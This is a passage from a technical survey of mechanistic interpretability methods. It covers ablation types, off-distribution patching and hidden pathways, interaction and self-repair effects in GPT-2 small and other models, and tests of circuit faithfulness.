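where P(x) is the model's ordinary output distribution on prompt x, D is the KL divergence, and Eₓ is the average over prompts. The idea is that a component's importance is the loss that remains when the network does as well as it can without that component's information.

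No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, which can't be below the smallest of them. This applies to zero, the mean and resampling. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss from these methods comes from spoofing, since the best constant gives the model no more information about the input than they do.

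There is no general formula for a*, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps. Li and Janson applied the method to each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, the older methods mostly measured disruption. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from patching with a matched prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

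The best constant depends on the set of prompts. If 90% of them have the same answer, for example, the constant may be a value that pushes the model towards that answer. Spoofing may also remain, because a component that always encodes something definite has no value that means "unknown". The search favours any value that lowers the loss, so it can also find one that activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely on complex tasks, where spare mechanisms would waste capacity. A small loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the network can do the task without the component's information, but it is weaker evidence about what the network does when that information is there.

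### States the network never reaches by itself

A replacement value can be ordinary on its own and still produce an off-distribution state. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so changing one neuron nearly always creates a combination of values that no real input would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a simple geometric version of this. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) both lie on the edge. If we patch the first coordinate of one into the other, we get c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

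√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

This is the worst case. If we draw both points uniformly from the disc, about 9% of patches land outside it. But Grant and colleagues also prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex regions that no such patch can leave. If the natural states fill any other convex shape, such as an ellipse or a tilted rectangle, patching between some pair of them will produce an unnatural state.

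They then measured divergence for three common methods.

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each layer, in 100 contexts and at four token positions.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. They compared 2,000 reconstructed activations from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
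- **Boundless DAS** learns which part of an activation represents a variable, and swaps that part between runs. They used 1,000 activations from a language model with seven billion weights.

Grant and colleagues mainly measured divergence using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was greater between intervened and natural activations than between two comparable sets of natural activations. They add that this shows only that divergence occurs, not that conclusions drawn from the methods are wrong.

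### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some changes to an activation have no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. The same can happen in a nonlinear layer. If its output depends only on the sign of a number, then replacing 3 with 0.5 makes no difference, even if 0.5 never occurs together with the rest of that activation. Grant and colleagues regard such divergence from the network's usual activations as harmless for many claims about a layer's overall function.

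Divergence can do harm when it activates a *hidden pathway*, some part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. One of their synthetic networks has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

g₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
g₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is g₁ + g₂ + g₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average of the A states minus the average of the B states is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds δ to a B state to turn it into an A.

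| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (g₁, g₂, g₃) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the intended answer. The first works entirely through g₃, which is zero in every natural state, while the second uses g₁, as the first A state does. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the first patch that the network normally recognises class A through g₃.

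Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The first patch then stops working, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused its success. The argument seems weaker than they suggest, because the correction also undoes the patch that worked through g₁. For both patched states, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states. This network gives that average a score of 0 and doesn't classify it as A.

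They also extend the network to show a *dormant* change, one that has no visible effect until the context changes. The extended network has three class scores: g₁ + g₂ + 0.5g₃ for A, a constant 0.25 for B, and g₃ + v − 1 for C, where v comes from the context and A wins ties. After the first patch, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5, so the network answers A when v is at most 0.75 and C when it is higher. In the natural states, the network answers C only when v is above 1.25. An experimenter who kept v at zero would see the switch from B to A but miss that the patch also lowers the value of v needed for C.

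### Telling the two apart

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses distance from natural activations as a warning sign. It flags patched activations that are far from the natural average, relative to the usual spread, and labels them "pernicious" if the patch also changes the result by at least a tenth of the original difference. A patch that works as intended can also have a large effect, so the label alone does not show that a patch is misleading.

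In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance measures on interventions whose correct classification they knew. They added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about seven billion weights, and made sure the pathways were inactive on all their test prompts. They then intervened on the models, and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these wrong-mechanism successes. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, was between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, natural-looking change can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

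A test that looks at later layers worked better. It limits each later neuron to the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

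In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. Pathways of that kind are probably rare, since the same check detected 80–94% of the planted examples. But it detected at most 2.6% of the pathways that stayed in range, so it can barely be used to estimate how common those are.

### The counterfactual latent loss

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train interventions to stay close to natural activations. It applies to DAS, which already trains a map to decide which part of the activation to swap. For each intervention, they collect natural activations in which the relevant variables have the values that the swap is meant to produce, and average them to get a target, h_CL. The counterfactual latent loss for an intervened activation ĥ is

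L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They add this to the usual DAS loss, with a weight ε, and leave the network's own weights fixed.

In the seven-billion-weight model, a small ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the success rate of the swaps. Another version of the loss compares only the parts of the activation that DAS identifies as causal. In a small synthetic classifier, training on this loss alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy on the swaps stayed above 99%. The learned map also transferred better to classes left out of its training. Across 30 training runs, larger distances in training went with lower accuracy on new classes, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in that accuracy.

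The method requires labels showing which natural activations have the right variable values, and these come from the researcher's hypothesised algorithm. The original dataset for the large model had few suitable examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. They tested the second version only on synthetic tasks. The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. The target can itself be unnatural because it is an average, like the average of the two A states above.

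Liu and Chen tried penalising unnatural activity in the later layers instead. They tested this in GPT-2 small with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

### Does it matter for the claim?

One reply is that an off-distribution state is a problem only for some conclusions. Grant and colleagues accept this themselves, and argue that no fixed list of harmless divergences can exist because what counts as harmless depends on the claim. A researcher may even want to push an activation in a direction that supposedly has no effect on later layers, to check that it has none. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately uses zero ablation to test the effect of switching off a group of heads completely, and interprets the results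 only as evidence about complete removal.

The reply is sound, but it helps less with the claim researchers most often want to make, that the network uses a representation in a certain way on ordinary inputs. A hidden pathway undermines that claim. As Liu and Chen note, such a pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, and who might therefore accept strong interventions. Even then, the claim to control the output covers only the contexts tested. In the extended toy network, for example, adding δ to the first B state gives A when v is 0 but C when v is 0.9.

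## Redundancy and interaction between components

The effect of patching a component depends on context, even when the replacement value is ordinary, because later layers combine the new value with everything else that reaches them. The resulting score therefore may not measure how much the component contributes by itself, and a small example shows that there may be no such amount.

Suppose the output is Y = M + B + kMB, where M is one component's activation and B represents everything else. Both M and B are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Restoring M in the corrupted run raises Y by 1 whatever k is, because B is still 0 and so the interaction term kMB stays at 0. Corrupting M in the clean run removes the interaction term along with M, so Y falls by 1 + k, which is 0 if k = −1 and 2 if k = 1.

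### Effects from four runs

Here a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the corrupted prompt when M has its clean value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use two unpatched runs and two patched runs to define the following quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 2 + k |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 1 |
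| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 + k |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 |
| Interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | k |

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The NIE minus the PIE is the interaction term (INT), and the total effect is the sum of the PIE, the pure direct effect (PDE) and INT.

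Papers use these names differently. Pearl originally defined the NIE as the quantity that this table calls the PIE. The table follows a convention from epidemiology, which *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) also uses and traces to Robins and Greenland. When a paper reports an "indirect effect", readers therefore have to check which prompt the rest of the network was running on.

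Despite the word "pure" in its name, the PIE is M's effect in one particular context, where everything else has its corrupted value. If we swap the labels on the two prompts, the PIE and the NIE change places, apart from their signs, and INT stays the same.

### A route around every component

The residual stream is a sum, so patching a head replaces only one of its terms. In GPT-2 small, the outputs of the other eleven heads in the layer and the stream that entered the layer continue to later layers unchanged, which lets information bypass the patched head. Information can also bypass a patched MLP, because the stream the MLP reads from continues past it.

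Let r be the bypass, h the patched component's output, and Ψ the function that the rest of the network applies to their sum, with primes marking values from the corrupted input. Noising measures Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′), and denoising measures Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′). Both measure the effect of the same change in h, but with a different r. Attention, MLP nonlinearities and normalisation can all make that effect depend on r. Patching the whole residual stream at every position would eliminate the bypass, but it would no longer isolate any one component.

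### What each ranking misses

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The clearest case is L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the three Name Movers. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting its output in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head's effect is 89% smaller when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt.

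| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
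| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Someone who used only noising would conclude that L9H6, a Name Mover, harms the task. Noising also moves the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

Denoising misses different heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name or locate its first mention. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one, L5H5, is in the top 26 by PIE. Restoring information about position does little when the corrupted prompt contains neither name.

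How much the NIE and PIE rankings disagree depends on the task. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation is 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word. It is 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on Greater-Than, in which the model completes a date with a later year. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL, the correlation is only 0.10, so the two directions give nearly unrelated rankings.

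### When interaction is small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a bound that accounts for this pattern. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass. The residual streams in the four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. The NIE is the change in Ψ along one side, the PIE is the change along the opposite side, and INT is the difference between them. Integrating over the parallelogram gives

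INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and so |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖,

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ and the maximum is its greatest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. Interaction is therefore negligible if the component hardly changes, if the rest of the network hardly changes, or if the later computation is nearly linear over the region. It is also exactly zero if the two changes simply add, even when each has a curved effect. In the example above, the mixed second derivative is k, which is also INT.

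Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on Tracr models, which are compiled from short programs so that the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component on any input. A method can therefore do well on these models without handling interaction.

The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a test, because finding the greatest curvature over a region of a large network is hard, while computing INT directly takes four forward passes.

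### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that asking what would have happened without an event can fail to identify that event as a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their standard example to neural networks. In the overdetermination case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If either throw is removed, the bottle still breaks, so neither seems to have mattered. In the preemption case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

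Mueller regards backup heads as preemption and expects that ablating one component at a time will find the active cause but miss the backup. This seems too optimistic about finding the active cause, because if the backup were perfect, ablating the active component would change nothing either. The measured effect can even have the wrong sign, as L9H6 shows.

Mueller recommends inserting a component's activation where it is absent as well as ablating it where it is present. Insertion finds overdetermining causes, which have a large effect when inserted (PIE) but none when ablated (NIE). It doesn't find a backup that is inactive on the clean prompt, because there is no activity to insert. Finding such a backup requires ablating the active cause and then measuring again.

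True overdetermination may be rare. Mueller notes that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model as of 2024, and that the effects of components with similar roles usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect. There is much more evidence of self-repair, meaning compensation after an ablation.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking that their circuit was complete. When they ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that directly affected the logits in the ablated model, and named the eight with the strongest effects "Backup Name Movers". Four of these closely resemble the Name Movers. The other four attend to the names in different ways, and some also copy the wrong name.

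Wang and colleagues suspected that redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness to damage. *The Hydra Effect* showed that dropout isn't necessary. It tested a Chinchilla model with seven billion weights, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. It compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's logit with all other layers held fixed, with the total effect of ablating the layer. In most layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

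When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

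### How much of it is repair?

Part of the effect is arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, which gives a smaller scale S′ and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda show that if no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

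If the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard the figure as rough.

Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the ablated one. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes an example, L10H7, one of the two Negative Name Movers. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. Ablating the heads that made the prediction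 leaves L10H7 with nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that all self-repair works in roughly this way. They had four models with seven to nine billion weights judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied those neurons' activations in steps along their dose scale, on which 1 is the original value and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. For a later component r, the contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

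E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

A component with negative γ_r already opposes the core neurons' signal in the intact model. This opposition weakens with the signal, and eventually the component supports the right verdict. An experimenter who ran only a full ablation could mistake this for a backup switching on. Of 81 later components, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had positive ones. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at other doses, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

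This is good evidence of standing opposition in that task, but it is not good evidence that self-repair has a single cause. Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and 13 of them had no reliable slope. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law.

Some heads also seem able to perform the same function as others. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. They suggest that many layers correct whatever error remains in the answer so far, so a later head does a task if an earlier one hasn't. They admit that this explanation is incomplete, because later layers don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, for example.

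### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair across six Pythia models, which share their training data and its order. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name, and divided the result into

H = D − R − B − N.

H is the drop in the logit difference, and D is the direct contribution the ablated heads had made. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of rescaling.

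At D = 0.5, repair in the smallest model (410 million weights) was about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly above its original value. In the largest (12 billion), 0.38 of the 0.5 was not repaired. Much of this gap comes from suppression, which normally lowers the logit difference by 1.1 in the smallest model but by only 0.2 in the largest. The other heads also respond less in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second model family, OPT.

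If the trend continues, single ablations will understate a component's importance less in large models than in GPT-2 small. But these results come from one task, and the models are small by current standards. The 70% repair in Chinchilla, measured on factual recall with whole layers ablated, suggests that the amount of repair doesn't depend on size alone.

### Ablating groups

When researchers ablate several components together, those components can also interact with one another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a simple case from Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. They call this excess the cross-interaction. If Y(S) is the output of the clean run with the set S ablated, then

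xINT(A, B) = [Y(∅) − Y(A and B)] − [Y(∅) − Y(A)] − [Y(∅) − Y(B)].

The interaction between components A and B is the amount by which the effect of ablating B grows once A is ablated. A positive value is typical of components that can substitute for each other. A negative value can arise when B relies on A, because ablating A leaves B with less to contribute.

The same formula explains a strange result in the indirect-object circuit. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Let A be the circuit and B the other 118 heads. Ablating B alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so

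xINT(A, B) = 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51,

or −2.52 before rounding. While the circuit is intact, the other heads help, and ablating them costs 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them *raises* the logit difference by 1.08. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

With more than two components, every subset of two or more has its own cross-interaction, so 26 heads have about 67 million. Their total is still easy to calculate. The heads' PIEs add up to 3.51 and their INTs to 2.15, so their NIEs add up to 5.66. Ablating the heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the cross-interactions within the circuit add up to −0.91.

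### Finding the backups

Cross-interaction directly tests whether a head is a backup, meaning that its effect grows when the Name Movers are ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this growth in some heads, including L10H2, whose effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2, which changes from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers have about the same effect with or without the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had selected heads by their direct effect *after* the ablation, so a head could be selected even if the ablation hadn't changed its effect.

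In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) search for backup heads by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen primary set removed. They rank the heads by how much their effect on the output distribution grows when the primary set is removed. This growth captures all of a head's interactions with the primary set together, and the compute required is proportional to the number of candidates. They also prove that measuring single components in the intact model isn't always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

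With the three Name Movers as the primary set, the method distinguished the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score computed from the intact model alone reached 0.665. For other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC was about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The AUROC of 0.941 makes the ranking look better than it is, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups. The average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the list, was 0.557.

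Gong and colleagues track the whole output distribution, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues track only the difference between two names, which may explain why the score is high even though three backups didn't respond. Gong and colleagues also found that their method improved on random choices of heads in eight other models. The method needs a primary set, so it can extend a partly known circuit but can't find one from scratch.

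### Should researchers remove interaction?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction term (INT) rather than try to remove it. Ranking heads by pure indirect effect (PIE) removes the interaction but drops the heads that detect the repeated name, and using nearly identical prompts removes it but hides the induction heads. They also find that INT helps indicate a head's role. In their data, negative INT is typical of Name Movers and the backups that resemble them. Positive INT with a PIE near zero is typical of heads that matter only when others are active, and positive INT with a negative PIE marks the two Negative Name Movers.

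INT is well worth reporting, because anyone who runs both noising and denoising already has the four outputs needed to compute it. Using it to infer a head's role is riskier. Vaidvanathan and colleagues already knew the roles from earlier work on this circuit, and the pattern has exceptions even there. Three of the four Name Mover-like backups have negative INT but don't respond when the Name Movers are removed. Induction heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive INT, but they interact differently with S-Inhibition heads. Ablating an S-Inhibition head makes the induction heads matter less, whereas it has a positive cross-interaction with the Negative Name Movers and reduces the harm they do. INT shows how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but finding out which other components are responsible takes joint ablations.

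The PIE also varies widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. A head's average PIE and INT over 1,000 pairs can therefore be precise and still poorly predict what the head does on any one pair.

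## Testing a claim about a whole circuit

Scores for single heads can't confirm a circuit, because a claim about a circuit also covers the connections between its components and implies that the rest of the network isn't needed. To test the claim, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the input to the output. There are other ways to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions 1990s work that described recurrent networks as finite-state machines.

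### Patching one connection

Path patching changes a component's output for only one of the later components that read it. It can be used to test, for example, the claim that an S-Inhibition head affects the answer by changing where a Name Mover attends.

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again. In the vector from which the Name Mover computes its query, subtract the S-Inhibition head's clean output and add its corrupted output.
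3. Let the Name Mover compute its attention from the altered vector. All other components still read the S-Inhibition head's clean output.
4. Let the later layers run as usual and measure the logit difference.

If corrupting the head's output to every component that reads it lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and corrupting it only along this one connection lowers the difference by 1.0, the connection probably carries most of the effect. To test a longer chain, the researcher passes the Name Mover's new output only to the logits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call a change to one connection "edge patching" and a change to a whole chain from input to output "branch ablation".

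### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It tests a complete hypothesis, including claims about what information a connection carries, which path patching doesn't test.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph that lists the components that matter, the property of the prompt that each one represents, and the earlier components that supply it.
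2. Pick a test prompt and work backwards from the output. For each component that matters, draw another prompt with the same value of the claimed property, and compute the component's activation from that prompt. Treat the component's own inputs in the same way.
3. Replace every activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on a random prompt.
4. Repeat this for many draws and compare the average performance with the intact model's.

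If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements should make little difference. A head can feed several later components that need different replacements, so the method makes a separate copy of the head for each path. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical.

An experiment described earlier works like one step of causal scrubbing. Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-Inhibition heads transmit only the position of the repeated name's first mention. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with unrelated names but the same position should then leave the logit difference unchanged. When Wang and colleagues made this replacement, the logit difference fell by 31%, so the hypothesis is incomplete.

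A large drop is evidence against a hypothesis, but a small drop is only weak evidence for it. The hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the prompt allows no real replacements, so it always passes. A small drop is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many activations to change.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let F(S) be the average logit difference when everything outside the set S is ablated, let M be the whole model, and let C be the circuit.

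- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M). The circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every subset K of C. The circuit and the model respond similarly when they lose the same components.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other circuit components such that F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) differs clearly from F(C∖K). Each component matters in at least one situation.

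The completeness criterion detects circuits that omit backup heads. Such a circuit could be faithful, but removing the Name Movers would make its performance collapse, while the full model's would hardly change. The extra set K in the minimality criterion also accounts for redundancy, because a backup head may matter only once the Name Movers are removed.

The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, so these criteria are useful only together with a preference for small circuits. Completeness is also hard to check. Even a circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test every one, so researchers can only test a sample or search for subsets that violate completeness.

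### What changes the faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small changes to the method, and the score varied widely.

The original test ablated whole nodes, although Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating all token positions gave lower scores. Replacing the mean with an activation from another prompt also lowered the score, although for edges that difference wasn't statistically significant. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it depended on which of the two names came first.

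Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. In the real data, some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% is therefore an average and doesn't mean that the circuit matches the model on typical prompts.

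Some of this sensitivity arises because different types of ablation test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a Tracr model that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but ablation with values from another input preserves it, so the edge can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined "correct" with the same type of ablation that the methods used.

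Readers can interpret a faithfulness score only if they know which ablation, prompts and metric were used to compute it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

### Formal tests of published circuits

It is also hard to say how high a score should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. They applied the tests to two circuits in Tracr models and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

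The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outperforms the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. The minimality test repeatedly adds a random path to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the new edges. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a clearly larger effect than removing most of these random edges.

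| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit reproducing 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail, because it would score below the model every time. The minimality failures seem more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests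 miss one.

A further test compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. These published circuits therefore capture part of how the model produces the behaviour, even though they include unnecessary parts and don't fully account for it.

Ablating the circuit itself was a less reliable check. When the replacement values came from a matched prompt, ablating the indirect-object or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This can happen when the circuit and the remaining heads have a negative cross-interaction.

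### Circuits found on resampled data

Automatic methods score every edge on a dataset and keep the highest-scoring ones, so the circuit they find can depend on which prompts the dataset contains. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with a bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repetition allowed, and searched for a circuit on each. They used three tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

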